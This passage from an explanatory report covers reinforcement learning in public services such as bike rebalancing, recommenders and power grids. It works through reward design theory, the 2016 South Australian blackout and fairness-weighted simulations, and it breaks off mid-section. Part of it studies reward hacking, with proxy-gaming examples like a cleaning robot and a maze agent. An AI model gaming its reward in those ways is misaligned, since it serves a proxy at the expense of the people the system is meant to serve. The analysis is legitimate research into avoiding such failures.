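# Reinforcement learning in public systems: its social consequences and the problem of setting its objectives

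## What reinforcement learning is and what counts as deployed

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number, calculated by a formula that the system's builders write. RL first drew wide attention through board and video games, where the score is part of the rules. Researchers and companies have since applied it to shared bikes, cooling plants, electricity grids, ride dispatch, medical testing and online recommendation, where someone has to decide what to score. This report asks how these systems have affected people and why a public purpose is so hard to write down as a reward. Answering both questions requires knowing what RL is and whether a given system was ever used beyond its builders' computer tests.

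### The bike truck

Commuters leave bike-sharing schemes with too many bikes in some neighbourhoods and too few in others. Operators use trucks to even out the supply, which is called rebalancing. Scarpel, Pettena and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Dynamic Rebalancing in Dockless Bike-Sharing Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to direct one such truck around 4.6 square kilometres of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Although the truck was simulated, the case has all the parts of an RL problem.

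The agent is the learning software that chooses the truck's actions. It bases each choice on the state, which consists of the truck's position, load and previous action, plus three values for each 300-metre square of the map. These values are the number of charged bikes, the time since the truck's last visit, and a score that rises above zero when forecast demand exceeds the bikes on hand. A square with a score above zero counts as critical. The truck can drop a charged bike, pick up or recharge a bike, drive to a neighbouring square, or do nothing.

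After each action, the reward function returns a number. Dropping a bike in a critical square scores 1, or 2 if the drop ends the shortage, and dropping one in a surplus square scores −0.5. Taking a bike from a surplus square scores 0.2. Taking one from a square that had enough bikes, which makes it critical, scores −2. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

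The next reward is only part of what the agent maximises. Its target is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Scarpel and colleagues set it at 0.95. Suppose the truck takes a bike from a square with a surplus (reward 0.2), drives to an adjacent square (0, leaving out some smaller terms in the researchers' formula) and drops the bike where it ends a shortage (2). The return is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.9025 × 2 = 2.005. If the bike comes from a square that could not spare it, the first reward is −2 and the return is −0.195, so the agent learns to leave that bike where it is.

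The discount factor also controls how far ahead the agent plans. At 0.95, the agent prefers a drop worth 2 to an immediate drop worth 1 if the truck can reach the larger drop within 13 steps. At 0.6, it would have to be one step away. A setting that looks technical can therefore determine whether the truck goes to a distant neighbourhood.

At the start the agent does not know which actions bring reward, so it explores by sometimes acting at random. In the Cambridge simulation all actions were random at first, about one in ten halfway through training, and one in a hundred at the end. The program keeps an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. In the simplest version of the method, after every step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the new state. There are far too many combinations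 of state and action to store in a table, so a neural network supplies the estimates. RL with such networks is called deep RL.

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It assumes that the present state and action contain all the information relevant to predicting the next state. In traffic control, for example, a concert that ends at eleven at night breaks this assumption unless the state includes some information about it.

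*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Rebalancing in Bike-Sharing Systems* (Liang, Jena and colleagues, 2024) uses a different reward for the same job, subtracting one point for every rider who could not rent or return a bike at the station they wanted. This is closer to what an operator cares about than the shortage score that Scarpel and colleagues used. A simulator can count such riders exactly, but an operator's trip records list only the trips people made. The shortage score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, and most public uses of RL need one.

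Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions under which deep RL works best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward that is hard to game, plenty of interaction to learn from, and a lot of computing power. They add that real problems rarely meet all of them. A bike scheme can buy computing power and use a simulator for the interaction, but neither settles what to reward, because people can disagree about what the scheme is for.

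### Prediction, planning and bandits

Supervised learning fits a model to past examples to make predictions, such as how many bikes people will want at half past eight, and the model is judged by its accuracy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this kind of predictive model from what RL produces, which is a rule for acting that takes account of the later consequences of each action. An engineer can still build a bike dispatcher without RL by combining a forecast with a hand-written rule, such as "go wherever the predicted shortage is largest". Someone watching from the street could not tell this dispatcher from one that uses RL.

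Classical optimisation also produces decisions to act on. Liang and colleagues compared their agent with a mixed-integer program, in which planners write the problem as equations and constraints and a solver searches for the best plan. To keep the equations manageable, planners usually divide the day into periods and let each truck visit one station per period. The RL agent avoided those restrictions. It had to be trained in a simulator, but then produced decisions in milliseconds. However, Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that RL lacks the convergence guarantees of exact planning methods and can settle on a poor policy without warning. In the survey's simulations, exact planning generally matched or beat RL on problems small enough for it to be used.

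A bandit is a simpler form of RL that learns which option gives the highest reward without modelling how its actions change later situations. If an app offered riders one of three discounts for leaving a bike at an emptier station, a bandit would learn which offer riders accept most often, but would not account for where the bikes are an hour later.

Rawat describes a practical test for telling these problems apart. It comes from Horizon, the platform behind an RL system for Facebook notifications, and involves fitting a model to logged data. If no feature of the state helps predict the next state, there is nothing to plan and ordinary prediction is enough. If no feature both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit is enough.

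### Where the learning happens

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, define a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences. This lets an agent learn by trial and error in ways no city would accept on its streets. The Cambridge agent trained for 200 simulated weeks, nearly four years of truck operation, and more than half of its actions in roughly the first year were random, according to the published exploration schedule.

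Unlike a real street, a simulator can also be rewound to an earlier moment or run in many copies at once. One algorithm that Vandergrift and colleagues examine uses up to 1,024 copies of its environment, whereas a system learning in a real city would have only one. They also show a learning curve in which performance rises and then falls. Someone who only wants to solve the simulator can save the best version and ignore the rest, but learning in live use would expose the public to the decline.

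Organisations with records of past decisions can train on those instead, which is called offline RL. YouTube did this for a system that proposes videos. As Rawat explains, its engineers trained on earlier recommenders' choices and gave more weight to those that the new policy would make more often than the old ones had. Weighting cannot recover the result of an action that nobody tried. Meta faced this problem in its automatic bidding for advertisers, where even a slightly poor policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. Its engineers added bounded random noise to the existing bidding rule and trained offline on the results.

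The third possibility is learning in live use, where the agent keeps updating its policy from its own results in service. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast this with a frozen policy, which engineers train, fix and install. A frozen policy suits a world that stays as it was during training, but a policy that keeps changing is harder for people to oversee. Some systems fall between the two. The Facebook notification system, for example, acted on a share of live traffic, with some exploration, and its engineers retrained it every day on the data it generated.

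### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops between a reinforcement learning system and the world, and much of the evidence on social effects depends on which loop was running.

In control feedback, observations determine actions through a fixed rule. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. The bike truck finds an empty square and unloads. This needs no learning, and control engineers have designed such rules by hand for chemical plants and heating systems.

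Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself. A smart thermostat checks how steadily it has held the temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace. A truck whose policy keeps missing the evening rush would set out earlier after an update.

Exogenous feedback happens outside the system, when society or the market responds to it in ways the agent does not model. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that finer control of heating could change what people regard as a comfortable home, and so change the electrical load of whole towns. Similarly, a dependable supply of bikes outside the station might persuade commuters to give up their cars, and the demand the agent trained on would no longer exist.

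The Cambridge simulator rules this out because it draws its trips from rates recorded in September and October 2022. Nobody in it takes up or gives up cycling in response to what the truck does. Good results in the simulator are therefore some evidence about the first two loops but not about the third. The loops are also not unique to RL. Gilbert and colleagues accept that a prediction model can cause both behavioural and exogenous feedback if engineers keep retraining it on fresh data. Their typology of design risks, which is based on the three loops, belongs with the theory of reward design.

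### From simulation to routine service

Robotics already has a scale for how far a system has come. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) sets out six levels, from simulation only (level 0) through laboratory tests and controlled real settings to a commercial product (level 5). Public services call for a different division, because software there often acts through an employee who can overrule it. Four steps cover the cases:

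1. Simulated only: every action takes place in software, even if the data come from a real city.
2. Advising a human: the output reaches a working operator, such as a truck dispatcher, who decides whether to follow it.
3. Field trial: the system acts on real equipment or real people, for a limited time or in a limited place.
4. Routine operation: the system runs as part of the ordinary service, with no planned end.

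A system's step reflects the use that the evidence documents, not its quality. Scarpel and colleagues report experiments on "real-world data", but their truck moved no real bikes, so it is at the first step. A one-week test on the Chinese shopping site Taobao in January 2021, which Rawat reviews, counts as a field trial whatever the company did afterwards. Advice is the hardest step to identify, because a dispatcher who accepts every suggestion has in effect handed over the decision, and only records of how often operators disagree would reveal this. Ratings also go out of date, since a system in routine use in 2019 may no longer be running.

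Most of the research literature is still at the first step. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most RL studies in areas such as building automation, traffic management, railways and river regulation have never reached a physical site, and attributes this to the difficulty of getting access to a suitable facility and its historical data. Vandergrift and colleagues say much the same about RL researchers in general.

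### When the label is in doubt

Companies seldom publish the algorithms they run, so outsiders disagree about what to call them. Whittlestone and colleagues count the cooling of Google's data centres among the practical applications of deep RL. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's data-centre operations as using predictions from trained models to adjust set-points (the target values for the equipment) and the distribution of load, which sounds like prediction plus optimisation rather than RL. Both descriptions may be correct for different years of the same programme, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

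Gilbert and colleagues observed in 2022 that many digital services combined occasionally updated predictive models with hand-designed rules. The services used this hybrid for ordinary engineering reasons: a video site has millions of possible actions, human behaviour depends on things that no app can measure, and engineers could retrain large models once a day at most.

Even a well-documented system may contain less RL than its description suggests. Rawat gives several examples. YouTube's learned policy was one of several systems that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations and built the page users saw. The published tests also do not show whether planning ahead contributed to the gain. At Meta, an ordinary formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers places the bids. RL chose those numbers, and the engineers discarded the neural networks after training. The Taobao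 design included a price-like action, but only the ranking score took effect in the live system.

A case can still be useful even if it is doubtful that the system counts as reinforcement learning (RL). A company that keeps retraining a click predictor and shows people whatever scores highest can miss its purpose in much the same way as a company with a badly chosen reward. However, such a case is weak evidence about what happens when software plans many steps ahead, which is what sets full RL apart.

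### What each kind of evidence can answer

Suppose a city wants to know whether a bike-rebalancing agent would serve its poorer districts worse. Theory can show what a given reward implies under stated assumptions, for instance that total trips across the city can rise while one district loses its bikes, but not how often that happens. A simulation can isolate the effect of the reward by running two rewards on the same week of demand, which is impossible on real streets, but its results hold only for riders who behave as the programmer assumed. A field trial tests that assumption on real riders, but only for as long as the trial lasts. Reports from operators cover longer periods, though the operators choose what to include.

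Statistics from cities where such systems already run could show who has a bike nearby and who doesn't, but often not whether the algorithm, the location of stations or the housing market is responsible. A case report on a single failure proves that the failure can happen and may show how, but not how often. A researcher has to ask the people involved who chose the reward and whether residents knew that anyone had chosen it. Contracts, design documents and statutes record what the operator agreed to pursue and what a resident can demand when the bikes stop coming.

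## Theory of why public objectives are hard to write as rewards

The manager of a bike scheme may care about trips, districts where few people cycle, the truck drivers' hours and the electricity bill, but a reward function will include only some of these goals. Theorists have worked out what happens to the omitted goals, and how far a proxy can differ from the real objective before raising one lowers the other. Economists had earlier met a similar problem in models where an employer sets incentives for a worker but can observe only part of the work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats those models as closely related to faulty rewards in AI, since in both cases effort goes to whatever the incentive measures.

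### Goals left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The reward covers only some of the attributes and always increases with them, and the agent keeps raising its reward for as long as it can.

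If the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that minimum, the agent could lower it a little further, put the freed resource into something that earns reward, and score higher.

Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and users' limited attention caps the sum of the quantities' squares at 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

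Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, which are rewarded, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which are not, for a total value of 16. As the agent shifts attention towards the rewarded attributes, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the agent ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so a manager who watches only the reward cannot tell when total value starts to fall.

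Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push total value below any given level. The theorem applies when moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resource it uses.

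Physical limits often violate the proviso. A district cannot have fewer than zero bikes, and one truck can move only so many in a day. A reward with a ceiling also falls outside the theorem, because if it stops rising once every district has enough bikes, the agent gains nothing more by depleting something else. An engineer can therefore fairly object to the word "unlimited", but a resident whose district has lost all its bikes already faces the worst case.

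Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could avoid changing any attribute the reward omits, so that a gain in reward is a real gain. Or people could revise the reward as circumstances change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, note that a designer has to specify what an agent should not do as well as what it should do, and cannot foresee every vase a robot might knock over. Penalising irreversible actions does not solve this, because the penalty is the same for breaking an egg to make an omelette as for setting the kitchen on fire. They instead reward the agent for keeping future tasks achievable. On its own, this reward would encourage a robot to take food away from a person who is eating it, because eaten food cannot be used in future tasks. They remove this incentive by comparing the agent's effects with a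 baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and ignoring whatever would have happened anyway.

The method worked in small grid-world tests, but it requires a baseline to be chosen beforehand, and public services rarely have an obvious one. If the bike truck does nothing, commuters leave the hills without bikes and fill the station forecourt with them. Whether a city should accept that as the baseline is a political question.

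For revising the reward, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show which attributes to include. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value of a little more of it, divided by the resource that this little more uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is total value and C measures use of the shared resource. In the recommender example, the formula gives a sensitivity of 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward revenue and engagement quality at first. The sensitivities are equal once all four attributes reach 5, and after that the designers should switch to rewarding the attributes they had ignored.

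If the reward always covers the most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes nothing, small increases in the reward are real improvements. If the agent might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. Keeping the right attributes in the reward also requires people who can see every attribute and know how much each matters, so officials who cannot measure well-being will not know when to start rewarding it.

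### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy can also go wrong by giving the right goals slightly the wrong values. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cover every such difference with one definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

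J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement on the proxy and is in fact a step backwards.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal occurs among the eight possible choices of rooms, because the kitchen's value is never large enough to outweigh a difference in the other two.

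The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day, and the attic too whenever a coin lands heads, on average earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The same is true in every finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. If the pair is unhackable, the two rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Consider lotteries that pick the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy ties with one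 of these lotteries on the true reward, at λ = α, and with one on the proxy, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the lottery halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α and β are always equal, and the rankings are identical. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help.

The definition treats the two rewards alike, so it applies to disagreement between people as well as to designers' errors. One resident's wishes can take the place of the true reward, and a neighbour's the place of the proxy. Unless one of them is indifferent or they rank every policy identically, some change to the bike scheme will please one and annoy the other, however the reward is written.

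However, finding that a reward can be hacked is much weaker than finding that an agent actually hacks it. The definition of hackability counts even the smallest reversal and includes policies that no agent is likely to come across in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Measuring how often it occurs requires experiments with deliberately wrong rewards.

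Their results also offer some support for restricting what an agent can do. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. An operator who lets the agent choose among a dozen tested truck plans can check all of them for reversals. A general safety limit, such as a minimum stock of bikes at the hospital, caps the damage but does not make the proxy safe, because it usually leaves open a continuous range of policies to which the impossibility theorem still applies.

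### Weights, limits and the Gini index

Most public services have several goals, which a designer can combine in a weighted sum. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one reward subject to limits on other quantities, such as a minimum level of service in each district. The choice affects who bears the loss when conditions worsen.

Suppose a truck can follow one of three daily plans, and the operator can also toss a coin each morning to choose between the two more extreme ones.

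| Daily plan | Trips in the centre | Trips in the outer district | Score if an outer trip counts once | Score if an outer trip counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre first | 100 | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Outer district first | 40 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Compromise | 65 | 28 | 93 | 121 |
| Coin toss (average) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 130 |

No weight makes the compromise the best plan, even though neither of the other two fixed plans beats it in both districts. The coin toss does beat it in both on average, so this is not a defect of weighting.

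This follows from the formula that Skalse and colleagues use for a policy's expected return, J(π) = Σ R(s,a)F(s,a). Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent does so, with later occasions discounted. Choosing between two policies at random therefore yields the average of their returns. As a result, the achievable combinations of returns form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Because the set is convex, every point on its Pareto front, where no goal can improve without another getting worse, has the highest possible score under some choice of weights.

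It may share that score with other plans. In the table, both extreme plans and every lottery between them score 115 if an outer trip counts 1.5 times as much as a central one. If the weight is slightly below 1.5, the agent always puts the centre first and the outer district gets 10 trips; if it is slightly above, the outer district gets 50. An official who wanted about 30 could keep adjusting the weight without getting it. If the official instead tells the agent to maximise central trips while averaging at least 30 outer trips, the best plan is the coin toss. This limit still implies a weight of 1.5, since each additional outer trip means 1.5 fewer central ones, but the official does not have to specify it.

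Weights and limits differ most when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks cut outer trips by 40 per cent under every plan. If outer trips count double, the best plan changes from serving the outer district first to serving the centre first, and outer trips fall from 50 to 6. With a minimum of 30 outer trips, the outer district keeps its 30 trips and the centre falls from 70 to 40. If the roadworks cut outer trips by half, no plan can meet the minimum, and someone has to decide what to give up.

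A limit on an average also does not guarantee that the limit is met every day. The coin toss gives the outer district 10 trips on some days and 50 on others. If residents need at least 25 trips every day, the best plan is the compromise, which no choice of weight would have produced.

Inequality is harder to handle than either district's total. The Gini index averages the gaps between every pair of districts and divides by twice the average level of service:

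G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of districts, xᵢ is the number of trips in district i and x̄ is the mean. If the truck makes 60 trips in the east and none in the west on Monday, and does the reverse on Tuesday, the index is 0.5 on each day, the highest possible with two districts, but 0 for the two days together. A daily penalty for inequality would give this schedule the worst possible score, although the districts end up equal. The index depends on a ratio of totals, so rewards for separate steps do not add up to it, and no choice of weights on such rewards lets the agent optimise it directly.

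Designers can work around this by adding running totals to the state and scoring the index once a month, but the agent then has far more states to learn about and rarely receives feedback. Setting a minimum for each district is simpler, because that is an ordinary limit on an expected return. It also avoids a problem with the index, which is 0 even when every district has equally few bikes.

### Writing a reward as making public policy

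None of this mathematics can determine whether an outer trip should count once or twice. Gilbert and colleagues argue that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy, because cities contain competing interests and reconciling them is not only a technical matter. They add that people often discover what they want from a service by objecting to it, for example by boycotting it or fighting over a zoning law. To "figure out" the right reward for driving in a city, a company would need a complete list of what matters there, which nobody can supply until people have had these disputes.

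Engineers can answer that cities had contestable objectives long before they had RL. Gilbert and colleagues themselves describe how pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets to cars, and jaywalking became the pedestrian's fault. They also note that poor rural areas in the United States went without electricity because people thought them unserviceable, until the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 funded cooperatives to supply them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related comparison with contracts, which people routinely leave incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write and enforce. A faulty reward should therefore be compared with the faulty rule it would replace. That comparison does not always favour the reward, because a clerk or a judge can interpret an incomplete rule by asking what it was for, while an agent will do whatever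 scores highest.

Gilbert and colleagues sort the designer's decisions into four choices and attach a risk to each.

The horizon determines how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on its brakes just before every stop sign. If the horizon is too long, the car may crawl along to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, infuriating the drivers behind it. Planning further ahead also takes more information, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that this risks inappropriate flow, in which information passes between people whose separate roles used to keep it apart. For example, a video site that plans for the long-term satisfaction of both video makers and viewers has to track both groups.

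*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) shows that an agent may choose differently from the person it works for simply because its planning horizon ends earlier. An AI assistant loses nothing more once an annoyed user leaves, but a disruptive answer may go on harming the user. Similarly, a truck agent that plans for a single day has no reason to leave the bikes where the next day's riders will need them.

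Defining a reward creates a risk of reward hacking. Gilbert and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for getting closer to a goal and learns to go around a maze instead of through it. Engineers can check for this by removing one term of the reward at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. But several versions of the reward may pass this test and still define the task differently. Teaching a child to wash dishes leaves the kitchen as it was, but designing a dishwasher involves deciding what counts as a clean dish and changes what the sink is for.

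Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from cases in which the reward captures exactly what a company wanted but the results harm other people. If a social media feed gains engagement by showing divisive posts, the reward may still match what the company wanted. Testing the reward against the company's intentions would not reveal the harm, so someone outside the company needs to be able to see the reward. Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers publish their choices in a document called a Reward Report.

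Pruning information means choosing what to leave out of the agent's inputs. A car that uses only physical distances at a four-way stop is easier to train than one that also processes pedestrians' glances and drivers' hand signals. If the simpler cars filled a city, changing everyone else's behaviour might become easier than changing the cars. Gilbert and colleagues call this regulatory capture. Economists normally use the term for agencies that come to serve the firms they supervise, and here the agency would rebuild the roads to suit a firm's sensors. Every model leaves things out, and an ordinary traffic light detects less than any of these cars, but a city can usually retime its own traffic lights and may have no such power over a private fleet.

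Training multiple agents together exposes a system to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once others respond to it strategically. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading programs reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that losses in one part of such a system cannot spread to the rest, a hard limit of the kind engineers favour.

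The typology is a useful checklist, but its choices do not match its risks as neatly as it suggests. A fleet that ignores pedestrians' signals has both pruned its information and left pedestrians' convenience out of its reward. The match is even weaker for the best-documented example in Gilbert and colleagues' account of energy.

### The South Australian blackout

All of South Australia lost power on 28 September 2016, according to the Australian Energy Market Commission's *Review of the System Black Event in South Australia* (2019). The grid used conventional controls, not RL, but Gilbert and colleagues expect similar failures to become more common as grid optimisation improves. They list Goodhart's law as the main risk in energy.

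In their account, extreme weather and reduced wind-farm output left South Australia short of power. The extra power it drew from neighbouring Victoria overloaded the Heywood Interconnector between the two states and cut South Australia off. They attribute the blackout to unclear rules for abnormal conditions and to communication failures between market operators and generators.

The official inquiries support the sequence of events better than the explanation. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) published its fourth and final report on the blackout, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016*, in 2017. According to Sustainability Matters' summary, *AEMO releases final SA blackout report* (2017), transmission towers blew over, and the repeated disturbances triggered control settings that suddenly cut the output of wind farms. AEMO's modelling indicated that without this loss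 the state would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) adds that the crucial setting was previously unknown. Neither the ordinary variability of wind nor shutdowns in high winds had been "material". "Reduced wind farm output" is therefore accurate only if it means that software cut production, not that the wind dropped.

For the failures of communication, Gilbert and colleagues cite the *Black System Event Compliance Report*, which the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published in December 2018. The AER found that AEMO had failed to comply with five clauses of the electricity rules, including a duty to take all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions, but had breached none of its core obligations. The report covered the period before the event, the restoration of power and the suspension of the market.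 The AER investigated the events immediately before the blackout separately, and some of the issues went to court. The report is evidence that AEMO did not do enough to stay informed, but not that this caused the grid to collapse.

AGL, an energy company with wind farms in the state, responded that its farms had complied with their design, the required standards and their licences. It said all its active turbines had ridden through at least three of the successive faults. AGL was defending itself, but its statement is compatible with AEMO's explanation, because a setting can satisfy a licence and still be wrong for the grid as a whole. The problem was not limited to wind farms. In a statement that a minister read to the Parliament of South Australia (2017), Dr Marxsen of AEMO listed earlier incidents at gas and coal plants. He said the common element was that complex control software had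 stopped generators from riding through voltage disturbances.

The 2016 blackout is a better example of missing information than of Goodhart's law. The operator did not know about a setting that turned out to be decisive, and nobody was gaming a measure. Nobody disputed the objective either, since everyone wanted the lights to stay on. The case also weakens the argument that hard limits contain the damage, because fixed settings on individual machines, including the one the operator did not know about, together helped to bring down the whole system.

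### Oversight, safety and data

Unlike a control setting, an agent that keeps learning may change its behaviour without anyone adjusting it, and Whittlestone and colleagues ask how anyone could supervise such an agent. They observe that in most current uses of AI, a person can approve or reject each decision. But a system that manages a building's energy may make so many small adjustments that nobody could review them, even afterwards.

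Engineers can have the system switch itself off and alert someone when a reading passes a threshold. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar check in Google's data-centre cooling, with two layers of verification against safety limits set by human operators. Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that such limits are always enough. A threshold will catch a dangerous temperature, but it will miss a policy that always heats the same tenants last while staying within every limit. Whittlestone and colleagues also expect economic pressure to reduce human involvement, because people are slow.

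Whittlestone and colleagues worry that an agent learning by trial and error might cut off a hospital's electricity before it learns not to. They accept that engineers can avoid much of this danger by training the agent in a simulator and freezing its policy before deployment, but wrote in 2021 that adequate ways of verifying even a frozen system did not yet exist. They also warn that better simulators could let a company develop a system entirely in private, giving the public fewer warning signs before it is deployed.

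An agent that keeps learning needs a constant supply of data. Whittlestone and colleagues worry that this will encourage cities to install sensors everywhere. Authorities could later use the records for policing or tracking immigrants, which would most affect groups that already face discrimination. Privacy techniques and more efficient learning may reduce how much personal data the agent needs.

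This concern conflicts with the obvious remedy for omitted goals, which is to measure more of them. A city that wants its reward to reflect how people in a poor district fare has to collect information about them. To count residents who looked for a bike and found none, for example, an operator might have to record where people open the app, including those who never rent a bike.

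## Simulation studies of bike-sharing

Simulations of bike-sharing let researchers test weights and limits on a concrete public service. Researchers can penalize the agent more for failing to serve riders in one district than in another, and then count how many riders in each district find a bike.

### The usual rewards

Some operators move bikes once or twice a day at fixed times, while others keep trucks running all day. Either way, researchers usually reward an agent for serving more riders or earning more revenue, and often subtract the cost of the trucks. Liang and colleagues use a reward that counts only lost demand. They generated test data from historical records, including the effects of weather, and their agent lost less demand than the mixed-integer program did. *Small Fleet, Big Impact* (2025) studies a scheme in which some of the shared vehicles drive themselves to where riders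 will need them. The agents that steer these vehicles receive a reward only at the end of the day, for the share of demand the scheme has met.

Operators can also pay riders to help rebalance the bikes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Rebalancing Dockless Bike Sharing Systems*, trained an agent to set these payments within a fixed budget. It offered riders money to take a bike from a neighbouring area instead of from an area that was running short. In simulations using data from Mobike, a Chinese bike-sharing company, the agent performed almost as well as an optimiser that could look 24 time periods ahead. Citi Bike in New York has run an incentive scheme of this kind.

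Most of these rewards count every lost ride equally, wherever it happens, which favours busy districts. Twenty extra bikes outside a railway station may all be in use by lunchtime, while twenty in a quiet suburb may serve five people. If the suburb is also a longer drive, an agent that weighs lost rides against truck costs will keep sending bikes to the station.

### The Padua model

Cederle, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) at the University of Padua tried to correct this by penalizing service failures more heavily in some places than in others. *A Fairness-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Operation and Control of Shared Micromobility Services* reports that their agent reduced inequality by up to 85 per cent while costs rose by 30 per cent. Both percentages depend on assumptions about riders, rewards and costs, which are easiest to follow in a smaller version of the model.

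That version comes from Cederle, Fabris and Susto (2025), in *Regulating Spatial Fairness in a Tripartite Micromobility Sharing System via Reinforcement Learning*. They sort a medium-sized city into central areas, peripheral areas (mostly residential and close to the centre) and remote areas, which they describe as "typically underserved suburbs and lower-income communities". Bikes arrive and leave at random, at average rates that depend on the type of area and the time of day. The simulator updates the number of bikes in each area every hour, and it records a failure if someone wants a bike when none is left.

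The table gives the average rates. The last column assumes that each set of rates runs for twelve hours and that every request succeeds.

| Area | Number of areas | Morning arrivals / departures per hour | Evening arrivals / departures per hour | Net change per area per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 60 | 0.3 / 2 | 1.5 / 0.3 | −6 bikes |
| Peripheral | 30 | 3.3 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 0 |
| Central | 10 | 13.8 / 7 | 10 / 13.8 | +36 bikes |

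The researchers invented these rates to resemble patterns in European and American cities. The rates do not entirely match the researchers' own description, in which more bikes leave peripheral areas than arrive there in the morning.

The rates also determine which users cannot find a bike. A remote area that no truck visits gains about 14 bikes in the evening period. About 4 more arrive in the morning, but 24 people want one, so 6 of them cannot get one, a failure rate of 25 per cent. Meanwhile, bikes accumulate in central areas.

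At 11 a.m. and 11 p.m. each day, the agent can add or remove up to 30 bikes in each area, in steps of five. It trains for 100,000 simulated days, and the researchers then test it over 100 days.

The model also treats the areas as independent. A bike that leaves one area is not added to another, and the areas do not share a truck or a fixed stock of bikes. This allows the researchers to solve a small separate problem for each category. They argue that the error is small in a large system because each area accounts for little of the traffic. But a fairness policy changes all the remote areas at once. If it prevented 6 failures a day in each of them, 360 more riders would set off every day, and the simulator would not add their bikes to the areas where they were going.

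### What the fairness weight does

The agent's reward for one area over half a day is, in simplified notation:

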